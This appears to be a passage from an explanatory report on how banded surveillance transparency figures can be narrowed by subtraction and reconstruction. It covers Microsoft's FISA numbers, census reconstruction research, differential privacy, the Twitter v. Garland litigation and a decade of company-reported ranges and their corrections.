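Halving the annual figure assumes that criminal requests arrived evenly through the year. A reader can avoid this assumption by subtracting the whole figure, since half a year's requests can't exceed the full year's. The strict minimum is then 31,000 − 24,565 = 6,435 accounts.

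This only works if the two figures count the same things. Both cover requests from US authorities at every level of government, and both count accounts rather than people, but they cover different services. Microsoft had bought Skype in October 2011, and Microsoft (2013) listed Skype's 2012 requests separately because Skype kept its records in a different format. The 24,565 accounts therefore exclude the 4,814 Skype accounts covered by US requests. The June total had to combine all of Microsoft's consumer services, presumably including Skype, so the fair comparison is with 29,379 criminal accounts.

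(The annual report also covered some business services, but Microsoft had only 11 requests about business customers in the whole world that year, too few to matter here.)

| | Skype left out | Skype included |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal accounts, all of 2012 | 24,565 | 29,379 |
| Minimum national security accounts, July–December | 6,435 | 1,621 |
| Estimate from halving the criminal figure | 18,700–19,700 | 16,300–17,300 |

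Including Skype cuts the minimum by three quarters. It also affects whether a reader could prove that Microsoft had received any FISA orders, which was what the government most wanted to hide. Microsoft had already said that NSLs covered at most 1,999 accounts in all of 2012. If the minimum were 6,435, at least 4,436 accounts would have had to come from FISA orders. NSLs alone could explain the correct minimum of 1,621.

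The band legally started at zero for national security demands, but even without proof, a reader with both reports could be nearly certain that Microsoft had received FISA orders. If it had received none, at least 29,001 of the year's 29,379 criminal accounts, or almost 99 percent, would have had to fall in the second half, which is implausible.

After the 2014 settlement, Microsoft published separate ranges for the same half-year. FISA content orders affected 16,000–16,999 accounts, non-content orders 0–999, and NSLs 0–999, for a total of 16,000–18,997. The estimate that includes Skype, 16,300–17,300, falls within that range. Reuters' method, which left out Skype, probably gave a somewhat high figure, but its conclusion was right: content orders alone made up at least half of the accounts in the June total. The strict minimum of 1,621 was also correct, though only about a tenth of the real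 number.

The later figures cover orders "received or active" in the period, while the June statement referred to orders received. The later range may therefore include accounts from older orders that the June total left out, so the close match could be partly luck.

The same subtraction doesn't work for the number of demands. US authorities sent Microsoft, including Skype, 12,227 criminal requests in 2012, and the combined total of criminal and national security demands for the second half was 6,000–7,000. Criminal requests alone could account for that total, so the minimum for national security is zero. Assuming half the year's criminal requests came in the second half, the estimate is between zero and about 900. Microsoft received few national security demands, but they named many accounts, so only the count of accounts revealed the surveillance. A band of 10,000 to 100,000 accounts would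 have blocked the strict subtraction, but it would have given customers much less information.

### Recovering hidden employment figures

A few people with calculators could do all of this. When there are thousands or millions of published figures, a computer can check every total against every part at once. Economists have done this with *County Business Patterns*, the US Census Bureau's annual count of jobs by county and industry.

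The law forbids the bureau to reveal an individual firm's operations, and many counties have only one or two firms in an industry. For these cells (a cell is one industry in one place), the bureau long replaced the number of jobs with a size range: 0–19, 20–99, 100–249, 250–499 and so on, up to 100,000 or more. Apart from the lowest and highest ranges, the top of each range is two to five times the bottom, so this scheme lies between fixed and order-of-magnitude bands. The bureau hid 55 to 70 percent of the most detailed county cells this way, depending on the year.

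Eckert, Fort and colleagues (2020), in *Imputing Missing Values in the US Census Bureau's County Business Patterns*, estimated the missing figures for every year from 1975 to 2016. They combined the size ranges with the requirement that jobs in detailed industries add up to the total for the broader industry, and that county jobs add up to state totals and state jobs to the national total. They then used a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under many constraints, to find the figures closest to the midpoints of the ranges among all those that fit. Each year involved 5 to 7 million combinations of place and industry, and the computation took about 20 minutes on a university cluster.

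In 2010, Autauga County, Alabama, had 33 jobs in agriculture and forestry, 27 of them in forestry and logging. The only other part of the sector was support services, for which the bureau gave the range 0–19. Subtracting 27 from 33 gives the exact number of support services jobs, which is 6.

By 2010, however, the bureau was also adding random noise to the figures it published, up to 2 percent in this case. The 33 could therefore be anything from 32.3 to 33.7 and the 27 anything from 26.4 to 27.6, which puts the hidden figure between 4.7 and 7.3. This small amount of noise in the neighboring cells prevented an exact answer, but the reader could still narrow the figure much further than the range of 0–19.

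The results for the whole data set are less dramatic than this example. Weighted by employment, most of the estimates stayed at the midpoints of their ranges, and 10 to 20 percent lay at the very top or bottom. This suggests that in many cells the adding-up rules left the midpoint as good a guess as any. Eckert and colleagues show that these rules can narrow ranges across an entire economy, but they had no access to the confidential figures, so they could not measure how often their estimates were right. They stress that nothing guarantees the estimates match the true employment.

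It also shows that midpoints can mislead. When Eckert and colleagues added up the midpoints of all the ranges, the total exceeded their own estimates by an average of 6 million jobs a year, excluding three years in which the open-ended top range distorted the sum. This is probably because small workplaces are more common than large ones, so the true figures cluster towards the bottom of each range. Adding up the midpoints of many published ranges for a secret program could produce an overestimate in the same way.

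In 2017 the bureau began to leave out any cell with fewer than three workplaces. This did more to prevent reconstruction than hiding the size of an entry had, because readers can no longer tell whether a missing cell contains a firm or is empty. Eckert and colleagues wrote that the change made it infeasible to apply their method directly.

### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The Census Bureau ran a much larger test on its own data and could check the answers. It had published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for single census blocks, which can have as few as one resident. Abowd and colleagues, many of them current or former bureau staff, used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to try to rebuild individual records showing the block, sex, age, race and ethnicity of each of 308.7 million people.

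The researchers could work out residents' characteristics in some blocks without a computer. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident, and separate tables showed that he was White, that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and that he was not Hispanic. For larger blocks, the researchers wrote each published count as an equation and used software to find a set of people that satisfied every equation.

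The published counts were exact, but most of the block tables grouped ages into ranges. Because the ranges overlapped, combining tables revealed more detail than any single table contained. The main table for each block used 23 age groups, such as 15–17 and 18–19, and another gave single years of age for people under 20. Together they gave the exact number of men and women in 38 age groups, with every age up to 21 separate.

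The main result was that in 70 percent of inhabited blocks, with 97 million residents, only one set of people fitted the tables. An attacker could establish this from public data alone, and would therefore know that the reconstruction was correct to within the age groups. Each additional table made this easier. Using 34 sets of tables instead of 32 raised the number of people in such blocks by 14.3 million, from 82.9 million.

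Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected to an earlier version of this work. He argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables and that each would attach different identities to the records, so a match based on one of them proved little. The objection matters because a range or a table protects a secret only as long as many different answers remain possible. Abowd and colleagues calculated how far any two reconstructions could differ. They found no possible difference for the 97 million people, and a difference in at most 20.1 percent of records for the whole country. Muralidhar's objection therefore doesn't apply to the 97 million, though it still has some force for the remaining blocks.

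Reconstructed records have no names on them. To identify the people they described, the researchers matched the records by block, sex and age to files that did contain names, then checked whether the race and ethnicity were right. They were right 41.2 percent of the time with commercial data from around 2010, and 77.9 percent of the time with more accurate data on names and ages. Guessing that everybody belongs to the most common group in their block was right 45.9 and 76.6 percent of the time, so for the average person the attack did little or no better than a guess.

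Reconstruction was far better than guessing for people who differed from their neighbors, because guessing the most common group is always wrong for them. In the fully reconstructed blocks, an attacker could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95 percent accuracy. The published tables exposed the people the bureau had most wanted to protect. The equivalent in surveillance reporting is a small service that nobody expected to find on the FBI's list.

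(The bureau had also swapped some households between areas before it made the tables. The reconstruction recovered the swapped records, which for some people were not their real answers.)

The census result doesn't carry over directly to a company that publishes six ranges every half-year. The 34 sets of tables contained about 5 billion independent statistics on inhabited areas, or roughly 16 for every person in the country, and in many blocks an attacker had more equations than unknowns. Under the surveillance rules, a reader has a handful of ranges for a handful of hidden counts, and can usually make only one or two useful subtractions. The danger grows gradually towards that of the census as a publisher adds categories, sites or shorter periods.

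### Bands compared with random noise

The Census Bureau added random noise to 2020 census data. A publisher using this method with a count of 340 might draw a random number, get −6, and print 334. Readers know roughly how large the random numbers tend to be, but not which one was drawn.

Differential privacy is a way of choosing the noise so that the publisher can state how much protection it gives. A method satisfies it at level ε (epsilon) if, for any two data sets that differ in a single record, no possible result is more than e^ε times as likely with one as with the other. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so the published figure would have been almost as likely if any given person had been missing. For a simple count, a publisher can reach that level with noise that keeps the published figure within 7 of the true count half of the time and within 30 of it 95 percent of the time.

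Bands don't guarantee protection for a single record, because the protection depends on how close the count is to an edge, which the publisher can't control. If the count rises from 340 to 341, the entry stays at 0–499 and the new demand is perfectly hidden, but a rise from 499 to 500 is certain to change the entry.

Differential privacy also lets a publisher track how much it has given away in total, because the values of ε add up. Ten reports at 0.1 count as a single release at 1.0, which raises the factor from 1.1 to 2.7. The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows, including the answers that defeated the brewery totals. Calculating a similar total for a series of bands would require guessing what else the reader knows.

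Bands guarantee that the published statement is true. If a company prints 0–499, the count is between 0 and 499, and an inspector who sees the real figure can confirm it. A company that adds random noise instead might print 334 for a count of 340. That figure is wrong, and an inspector would need to see the random draw to know whether the company followed the rules or lied. Being able to check the statement against the real figure alone matters when the public has reason to distrust the publisher.

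Bands also protect a figure that doesn't change better than random noise does. If a publisher adds fresh noise to the same count in every report, readers can average the results, and the average of a hundred reports would be about ten times as accurate as a single report. Publishing the band 0–499 a hundred times reveals no more than publishing it once.

More fundamentally, differential privacy hides individuals while revealing the total, as a census requires, but a government with a secret program usually wants to hide the total. Noise that hides the difference between counts of 340 and 341 would have to be 500 times as large to hide the difference between 340 and 840 equally well. That would typically mean noise in the thousands, which would make the published figure useless to the public. A band of 1,000 hides the same difference, provided readers have no other figures to combine it with.

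The choice between bands and noise is now a political issue in the United States. On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned noise from all new publications by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order makes "coarsening" the preferred method and defines it to include rounding, grouping and "the use of ranges". The agencies may withhold figures only as a last resort. The department says its aim is accuracy, and the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) acknowledges concerns that noise had made its statistics less accurate and less trustworthy.

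The agencies have had to change their plans. The Bureau of Economic Analysis was about to start adding noise to its figures but switched to aggregation and rounding. It expects this to let it publish more data. The Census Bureau is looking for another way to protect *County Business Patterns* and plans to release a trial product for the 2030 census in mid-2027. It acknowledges that the new methods can reduce the detail it publishes, especially for small areas and groups.

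Many privacy researchers think the order is a serious mistake. One of them, Damien Desfontaines, predicts in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that future releases will be either useless compared with past ones or "incredibly unsafe". He adds that the bureau chose differential privacy for 2020 because it kept the statistics more useful than the other options that stopped the reconstruction attack. Abowd and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they tested the alternatives. Dwork calls the order politically motivated and argues that it will weaken protection, make the statistics less useful, or both.

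This dispute is mainly about detailed data, though. Dwork accepts that coarsening and withholding figures worked well enough for most national economic series, but says they failed for fine detail about places and industries. One or two national ranges for a secret program would be much more like those national series than like data for a census block. They would lose that advantage if the government broke them down by site, agency or type of equipment.

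## The evidence of harm put before the courts

US officials have maintained since 2013 that adversaries would use what they learn from narrower bands to escape surveillance. Calculation can show what a narrower band reveals, but not whether anyone would act on it. Officials made the claim to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, then to the Senate, and then in a nine-year lawsuit brought by Twitter, where it was tested most fully.

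### What officials said in 2013

In its *Response of the United States to Motions for Declaratory Judgment* (September 2013), the U.S. Department of Justice argued against letting Google, Microsoft and three other companies publish exact counts. It said the counts would show adversaries what the government could collect from a particular provider, when it had gained the ability to collect from a new service, and which services it was not watching. Adversaries could then use a service they knew to be safe to plan an attack or a theft of state secrets. An adversary who knew that a service was under surveillance might also stay on it and feed the government false information, which could put government personnel in physical danger.

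The public copy redacts most of the detail behind these claims. The government did explain publicly that it accepted combined totals because a figure that mixes NSLs with FISA orders and criminal warrants doesn't show whether a company handed over a customer's name or the full text of their e-mails. It objected to detail about individual companies but was not much concerned about national totals, which it had promised in August to publish every year for each main type of FISA order.

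Robert Litt, the top lawyer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and Bradford Wiegmann, a senior Justice Department lawyer, gave a Senate subcommittee more concrete examples that November. In their written statement, *Joint Testimony of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence*, Litt and Wiegmann (2013) warned that company figures would give adversaries a "roadmap" and added that they could say more in a classified setting.

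The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Surveillance Transparency Act of 2013* (2014) includes a transcript of Litt's and Wiegmann's spoken remarks. Litt said that if a company reported no orders for years and then suddenly reported some, adversaries would learn that the government could now collect from it. Wiegmann described a company whose count "goes up dramatically" the year after it launches a new service.

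The harm Litt describes can occur only if readers can tell zero orders from a few, so a lowest band of 0–499, or even 0–99, would usually prevent it. The harm Wiegmann describes requires only a large jump in the reported figures, which the delay for a first order on a new service is presumably meant to hide.

Senator Al Franken, who chaired the hearing, had written a bill to let companies publish figures for each type of FISA order. He reminded Litt that Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA and the CIA, had recently called Gmail the preferred internet service of terrorists. Franken asked why publishing a count of orders would do harm if Hayden could say that. Litt answered that, as far as he knew, Hayden had not consulted his office before making the remark.

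Franken then cited the annual report on wiretaps in criminal cases. In 2012, federal prosecutors in Manhattan obtained 48 wiretap orders for mobile phones and those in Brooklyn obtained 5, yet nobody claimed that criminals were moving to Brooklyn as a result. Wiegmann replied that everyone knows the police can tap a phone, while outsiders do not know which communications technologies the intelligence agencies can intercept. This difference is real, but it matters most for new or obscure services and much less for Gmail, which any careful terrorist would already assume the government can search.

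Wiegmann also said that the government was less concerned about NSL counts, because an NSL obtains records that a company already holds and reveals nothing about interception. The reporting delays in the 2015 law reflect this lower concern, but the band widths do not.

### The mosaic argument

The government used the mosaic argument to explain how publishing even one company's count could cause harm. Under this argument, an adversary can combine published facts that look harmless individually and learn something that no single fact reveals. The FBI told the surveillance court that it had considered this risk when it classified the companies' figures. The government added that judges should defer to the FBI, because only someone who knows the other facts can tell how much a new one adds. It also predicted that if the five companies won, others would publish too, and adversaries could soon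 compare every major provider.

Suppose five messaging services report 310, 95, 40, 12 and 0 FISA orders for content. None of the first four figures is much use to a spy on its own, but side by side, the five suggest that the last service is the safest. The zero may mean that the government cannot collect from that service, or only that none of its targets use it, but a spy choosing where to talk doesn't need to know which.

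The principle that facts can reveal more together than separately is sound, as Reuters' subtraction of Microsoft's figures showed. The argument's weakness is that it has no natural limit, since any fact might be the one that completes the picture. One way to limit it would be to apply the "leave-one-out" test from the census research to each figure. If the government did this in 2013, it did so in the redacted parts of its evidence.

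### The case for exact numbers

Google had been publishing its NSL ranges since March 2013, which gave it some experience to set against these predictions. That June, its chief legal officer, Drummond, told the attorney general and the FBI director that there had been "no adverse consequences" (*Asking the U.S. government to allow Google to publish more national security*, 2013).

This is weak evidence. If a suspect had read the ranges and left Gmail, the FBI might have noticed, but Google would not have known why the suspect stopped using the account. Only three months had passed, the bands were 1,000 wide, and they covered the type of demand that worried the government least. Still, the government could have contradicted Google in its public argument that September, but instead it cited the NSL ranges as an example of its openness.

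Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, made the fullest case for exact numbers when he testified at the same hearing as Litt and Wiegmann. *Statement of Kevin S. Bankston* (2013) relied mainly on the criminal wiretap reports, which for decades have given the number of wiretaps in each county, the crimes under investigation, and the length and cost of the taps. Bankston said nobody had ever shown that the reports tipped off a target or helped organized crime.

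He also argued that ranges add no protection when a company is large. If Dropbox reported FISA orders for 153 customers instead of "less than 500", or Microsoft reported 1,433 NSLs instead of 1,000 to 2,000, no suspect could tell from either version whether the government had targeted them.

That is a good answer to the fear of alerting individual suspects, but the government was more worried that adversaries would choose a safer service. On that worry, Bankston pointed out that companies that had received no demands were already free to say so, and that officials themselves kept naming the services that terrorists use. A month earlier, NSA director Keith Alexander had listed Gmail, Facebook and Twitter in testimony to the Senate.

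Neither point addresses the case of a small service that has just received its first order, and Bankston partly conceded this. If Congress insisted on ranges, he wanted it to require them only where the number of demands or users was very small. He said that judging surveillance by a single combined number was like asking a doctor "to diagnose a patient's shadow", and he considered separate ranges for each type of demand far better.

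### Twitter's draft

Twitter had taken no part in the talks that led to the 2014 settlement, but the government applied the same limits to it. On 1 April 2014 the company sent the FBI a two-page draft report on the second half of 2013 and asked which parts it could not lawfully publish. The Ninth Circuit's *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), the eventual appeal ruling, lists what Twitter wanted to include:

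- exact numbers of NSLs and FISA orders, including "zero" where that was true, either overall or for a particular kind of FISA order
- separate ranges for NSLs and FISA orders, in bands of 100 starting at 1–99
- a combined range for both, in bands of 25 starting at 1–24
- comparisons with the permitted bands and with the five companies in the settlement, and a general description of how much surveillance its users faced

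The FBI took five months to reply that the draft contained classified information. Twitter could tell its users that surveillance affected only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of them, but not what the percentage was. Twitter sued in October 2014 and revised its claim after Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act.

Because the government was restricting speech based on its content, the courts applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in US constitutional law. The government had to prove that the restriction was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Nobody disputed that national security is a compelling interest, so the outcome depended on whether a looser restriction would have protected it equally well.

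### The evidence fails, then succeeds

The government first relied on two declarations by Michael Steinbach, the head of the FBI's National Security Branch, one public and one for the judge alone. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found both inadequate. She wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Government's Motion for Summary Judgment Without Prejudice* (2017) that Steinbach had given a generic and "seemingly boilerplate" account of the mosaic theory and had not explained what an enemy could infer from Twitter's own figures. She also wrote that he had not considered how many demands were involved, or that Twitter had hundreds of millions of users among whom a target could hide.

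She also found no evidence that Congress chose its bands because it had determined that anything narrower would be dangerous. That fits the House committee's report, which explains the bands only as a version of the earlier settlement.

The judge pointed out that the government had classified its own national totals of NSLs and FISA orders for 2013 as Top Secret. It released them in June 2014 and did not report that any exceptionally grave damage had followed. This suggests that a high classification is poor evidence of how much harm a number would do. It doesn't prove that Twitter's figures were harmless, since the government had always considered company figures more sensitive than national ones.

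The judge let the government try again with better evidence and ordered it to process security clearances for two of Twitter's lawyers. One of them, Lee Rubin, passed the FBI's background check in September 2018. The government still refused to show him Steinbach's secret declaration, arguing that helping a private company sue the government did not give him a "need to know".

When Twitter asked the judge to overrule this, the attorney general invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a case to protect national security. He supported the claim with a new secret declaration in which another FBI official, Michael McGarrity, explained the danger in much more detail. In June 2019 the judge said she was inclined to change her mind.

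The government then filed public and secret declarations by Jay Tabb, who now headed the National Security Branch. It won in April 2020, when Twitter's figures were more than six years old. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Government's Motion for Summary Judgment* covers the evidence of harm in a single paragraph. The judge found that the declarations explained why "mere aggregate numbers", even years old, could lead to grave or imminent harm, and that no narrower restriction would be enough.

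She still rejected the government's legal argument that a duty to keep each order secret automatically covers the total number of orders. She considered disclosing an individual order completely different from disclosing the total, a distinction Congress had recognized by letting companies publish totals in bands.

### Three harms with different causes

Three appeal judges upheld the decision on 6 March 2023. According to Tabb's public declaration, which the Ninth Circuit quotes at length, Twitter's figures would reveal:

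- increases and decreases in collection over time, which would show whether the government was focusing on the platform
- whether the government was collecting content or only non-content
- whether and when Twitter had received a particular type of demand at all, which could point to the government's capabilities and the locations of its targets

Tabb also made a version of the mosaic argument, saying that other companies would "almost certainly" seek to publish the same detail. Twitter objected that the FBI should have judged its report in isolation, but the court saw nothing wrong with considering what adversaries could learn by combining it with other reports.

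The court ruled on Twitter's draft as a whole. It did not say whether bands of 100 would have been acceptable if they had started at zero, although the two choices have quite different effects. The table assumes that a company publishes a separate band for each type of demand:

| What readers could learn | Bands starting at 0–99 | Bands starting at 1–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises and falls over time | When the count moves into another band | The same, plus the arrival of the first demand |
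| Whether the government collects content | Only if there are 100 or more content orders | From the first content order |
| Whether a type of demand arrived at all | Only if there are 100 or more | From the first demand |

How much readers can learn about trends depends mainly on the width of the bands. If a company's FISA orders rose from 120 to 340, bands of 100 would show 100–199 and then 300–399, so readers would know the increase was between 101 and 299. Bands of 500 would show 0–499 both times. Bands of 100 would cause some of the harm that Tabb described from revealing trends, though they would still hide most small changes.

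The public can tell that the government collects content from a company only if the company reports content orders separately, which the law already allows in bands of 500. Microsoft's reports of more than 14,000 accounts affected by content orders show that the government collects content there. Narrower bands would also reveal collection at companies with a few hundred orders, and a band starting at one would reveal it at companies with a single order.

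Whether a report shows that any demand arrived depends almost entirely on whether its lowest band includes zero. In Twitter's format, the hypothetical firm with 40 NSLs and 12 FISA orders would report 1–99 for each, which confirms that it received both. Bands starting at 0–99 would confirm neither. Twitter's combined format would give the firm's 52 demands as 50–74, which confirms that demands arrived but hides the mix of types. Trends would also be easier to follow than in bands of 100.

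Congress had already accepted bands of 100, though only for delayed, combined totals. So the objection to the bands of 100 in Twitter's draft was weaker than the objections to its exact counts and to its distinction between zero and one.

### Saying "zero"

Some companies use a warrant canary to signal whether they have received any secret demands of a particular kind, without publishing a count. A warrant canary, named after the canaries that miners once carried to warn them of gas, is a regular statement that the company has received no such demand. If the statement disappears from the next report, readers infer that a demand has arrived. Apple's 2013 statement about Section 215 could work this way.

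Companies that use canaries assume that no court would order them to keep printing a statement that had become false. If a canary appears every six months, its disappearance shows when the first demand arrived to within about half a year, which is the kind of signal in Litt's example.

A company that received some types of demand but not others has less freedom than one that received none. The Ninth Circuit gives the example of a company with four FISA orders and no NSLs. If the company reports in bands of 500, it must report 0–499 for NSLs and cannot say that it received none. Twitter wanted the right to say "zero" in that situation as well.

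Twitter gave the district court reports in which Adobe, Cisco, Automattic, Wickr and Nest had each already stated that they had received no national security demands in at least one period. The judge accepted that the reports existed, without confirming that they were accurate, but did not discuss them when she ruled on harm.

These reports weaken the government's case, because anybody looking for an unwatched service could already find five candidates. They also show that companies with nothing to report do say so, which reduces the protection that a band starting at zero gives everyone else.

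### How far the rulings can be trusted

The government won under the strictest test available. The first judge to hear the case had read secret evidence in 2017 and rejected it, so her later change of mind is some evidence in the government's favor. The appeal judges also studied the secret declarations and called Tabb's "compelling". It is therefore reasonable to believe that the government had specific concerns about Twitter's draft, and not just a general preference for secrecy.

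But the decisive evidence remains secret. Judge Daniel Bress wrote for the Ninth Circuit that its analysis "depends principally" on what the judges had learned from the classified material. No opponent tested that material. With access to it, a lawyer for Twitter could have asked whether any adversary had changed services after reading a transparency report, or whether bands of 100 starting at zero would have caused the same harm. Bress acknowledged that Twitter could not respond to what it did not know, but the court held that the public versions of the declarations had given the company enough information to make its arguments.

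The public evidence consists mostly of predictions. The government told the surveillance court in 2013 that its adversaries do gather published information and change their behavior to avoid surveillance, but the support for this claim is redacted. The passages the judges quote from Tabb's declaration describe what adversaries "reasonably can be expected" to do and give no example of an adversary doing so.

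In a separate opinion, Judge Lawrence VanDyke agreed with the result but thought the secret material was unnecessary. He matched each restriction to a harm. The permitted ranges hide trends, starting the bands at zero hides whether collection has begun, and requiring a band for every type of demand hides which types the government uses. This reasoning is correct about what the figures would reveal, and anyone can check it, so the case for bands that start at zero doesn't depend entirely on trusting secret evidence.

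VanDyke, however, required much less proof than a scientist would. He held that the government needed to show a logical connection between the figures and the harm, with reasonable specificity, and that courts should defer to its factual judgments on national security. Meeting that standard shows that harm is plausible, but not how likely or serious it is. He also reasoned that the restrictions were not too broad because they covered only what Congress and the executive branch had judged harmful, but Twitter was disputing whether that judgment was right.

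EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) supported Twitter in the appeal. They saw the case as one of prior restraint, in which the government stops speech before anyone has heard it. The Supreme Court had held in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, that a censor must go to court quickly and prove its case there. Twitter had to start the lawsuit itself, and the appeal ruling came almost nine years after it had submitted a two-page draft.

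The Ninth Circuit held that the *Freedman* rules do not apply to information a company receives from the government in confidence. Other judges have been more sympathetic to the civil liberties groups' view. In 2008 a federal appeals court in New York applied the rules to gag orders on individual national security letters. Judge Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the review of Twitter's figures closely resembled a censorship system, although she ruled for the government.

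The criticism also affects how much weight the evidence of harm deserves. Courts normally expose exaggerated claims by giving a well-informed opponent a prompt hearing. Twitter's hearing was not prompt, and it was closed to the company's lawyers on the main point. In January 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal by X Corp., as Twitter was by then called. That left the ruling in force across the western states, including California, where Google, Apple and Meta have their headquarters.

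## What the published surveillance ranges have shown

Twitter lost its case, so companies still have to use the bands that Congress set in 2015. Several have been publishing ranges since 3 February 2014, a week after the settlement, so readers now have more than a decade of reports to examine.

Liedtke (2014), in *Internet firms release data on NSA requests*, reported for the Associated Press that Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook, LinkedIn and Tumblr all released figures that day. Four of them gave these ranges for the number of accounts affected by FISA content orders in the first half of 2013:

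- Yahoo: 30,000–30,999
- Microsoft: 15,000–15,999
- Google: 9,000–9,999
- Facebook: 5,000–5,999

These companies reported each category separately, in bands of 1,000. Apple and LinkedIn each reported a single total for all national security demands, in bands of 250, and each total was in the 0–249 band, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Internet Giants Disclose FISA Surveillance Requests For Customer Data*.

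Readers could learn very little from the number of demands, because almost every company reported 0–999, but the number of accounts was more useful. Yahoo had the largest figure, and WILL's *Tech Companies Release Details On Surveillance Data* quotes the company's reply that government requests of every kind worldwide had covered less than 0.01 percent of its users.

### Growth at the large companies

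Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, which owns Facebook, now all report separate categories in bands of 500 and wait six months before publishing FISA figures. Apple switched to this structure with its figures for 2018. The table gives the number of accounts under FISA content orders. Its recent figures come from the companies' pages, including Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* and Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2024* (2024).

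| Company | Jan–June 2013 | July–Dec 2022 | Later figure | Growth since 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 14,000–14,499 (corrected) | 106,000–106,499 | 118,000–118,499 (July–Dec 2023) | 8.1 to 8.5 times |
| Meta | 5,000–5,999 (Facebook) | 146,000–146,499 | | 24 to 29 times |
| Microsoft | 15,000–15,999 | 20,500–20,999 | 33,500–33,999 (Jan–June 2025) | 2.1 to 2.3 times |
| Apple | 0–249 (all demands) | 34,500–34,999 | 75,500–75,999 (Jan–June 2025) | at least 303 times |

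(Meta calls its figure a range of "requests", but a number that large must refer to accounts.)

The bands give Google's growth to within about 4 percent and show that in late 2022 Meta had 37 or 38 percent more accounts under content orders than Google. Microsoft had substantially more of these accounts than Facebook in 2013 but the fewest of the four companies by 2022. The bands set no upper limit on Apple's growth because its first figure could have been zero.

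The series also show decreases. The number of accounts at Microsoft fell by 5,001 to 5,999, or about 30 percent, from the second half of 2015 to the first half of 2016.

The number of requests can fall while the number of accounts affected rises. Google reported 500–999 content requests for each half of 2018 and 0–499 for every half-year from 2019 to 2023, while the accounts affected rose from about 63,000 to 118,000. If the accounts reported for each half-year all belong to requests counted in that half-year, the average request covered between 14 and 29 accounts in early 2013 and at least 236 in late 2023. Someone who looked only at requests would conclude that surveillance of Google's users had declined.

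### What readers still cannot tell

The published ranges still show almost nothing about companies that receive few demands. OpenAI uses the combined structure and reported 0–249 demands affecting 0–249 accounts for the second half of 2025. Apple reported the same pair of ranges for three half-years before its demands reached 250–499 in late 2014. Because 0–249 includes zero, Apple's demand count had not confirmed until then that it had received any.

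The lowest band reveals a little more as gag orders end. Google explains in its log of corrections that the FBI lifted the gag on one NSL from the second half of 2015, so in October 2016 Google changed its entry for that period from 0–499 to 1–499. The entry has since risen to 12–499. Lifted gags also explain the 11–499 in Google's table for late 2021. A band that starts at zero can therefore hide a company's first NSL for years, but not necessarily permanently.

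None of the ranges counts people. Microsoft's general counsel warned of this when the company published its first figure, according to SecurityWeek. Adding the half-yearly ranges together takes the total even further from a count of people, because Microsoft includes orders that were already active. An account that stays under surveillance for five years can appear in ten reports.

The ranges also don't show why a company's numbers rose. Meta's increase could reflect more foreign targets or wider use of the same legal powers. Part of it may come from growth in the number of people using its apps, since Meta's *Government Requests for User Data* covers Instagram and WhatsApp as well as Facebook. Microsoft's fall in 2016 is just as hard to explain.

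A change in how a company counts requests can look like a change in surveillance. Apple reported 16,005–16,249 requests for the second half of 2017. For the next half-year, its three categories totaled at most 1,497. Apple had stopped counting each request and begun counting each order or letter, which may contain many requests. A reader who missed the note explaining the change would think demands had fallen by more than 90 percent.

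### Ranges that were wrong

Companies have repeatedly had to correct their ranges, often by much more than the width of a band. Google narrowed its first figure for early 2013 to 9,500–9,999, then raised it in 2017 to 14,000–14,499, which means the earlier figure was too low by almost a third. Its content figure for the first half of 2016 went from 18,500–18,999 to 25,000–25,499 and is now 22,500–22,999.

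The 2017 correction also solved a small mystery. Liedtke had noticed an "unusual spike" at Google in the second half of 2012, when the range was 12,000–12,999, well above the half-years on either side. He wrote that the government's restrictions prevented any explanation. Google later left that figure alone but raised its neighbors, and the spike disappeared:

| Half-year | Before the 2017 correction | After |
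|---|---|---|
| Jan–June 2012 | 8,000–8,499 | 10,500–10,999 |
| July–Dec 2012 | 12,500–12,999 | 12,500–12,999 |
| Jan–June 2013 | 9,500–9,999 | 14,000–14,499 |
| July–Dec 2013 | 15,500–15,999 | 15,500–15,999 |

Facebook found a similar error in an internal review. *Sharing Our Latest Transparency Report*, by its deputy general counsel (Sonderby, 2019), described a "significant undercounting" of accounts in FISA content requests, going back to 2015. Facebook had shown each set of figures to the government before publishing it, but this did not reveal the error, so government review did not guarantee that a range was right. Officials may not have compared the figures with their own records, or may have had no matching count.

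In 2024 Meta corrected its figures for three more half-years. For the first half of 2022, it had reported 145,000–149,999, a band ten times as wide as the law requires, but the true figure was below that band, at 135,500–135,999.

An error in a published range can also lead to mistaken news coverage. In April 2017 Microsoft reported receiving 1,000–1,499 FISA content orders in the first half of 2016, up from 0–499. Fortune (2017) covered the increase, and BetaNews' *Microsoft transparency report reveals first National Security Letter* called it a doubling, a fair reading of the two bands. Microsoft then corrected the new figure to 0–499. Its table lists 1,000–1,499 as the number of accounts under non-content orders in the same half-year, so someone probably copied that figure into the wrong column.

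For the largest recipients, counting errors have therefore caused more uncertainty than the bands. Outsiders can't detect most of these errors, because an incorrect band looks the same as a correct one. The companies themselves made all of these corrections.

### Ranges that the press misread

Liedtke's article also shows how easily a range can be misreported. He wrote that companies such as Google and Microsoft had to provide information on "as many as 10,000" accounts in six months. That is the top of Google's range for early 2013, but Microsoft's range started at 15,000, and Google's range for the previous half-year started at 12,000.

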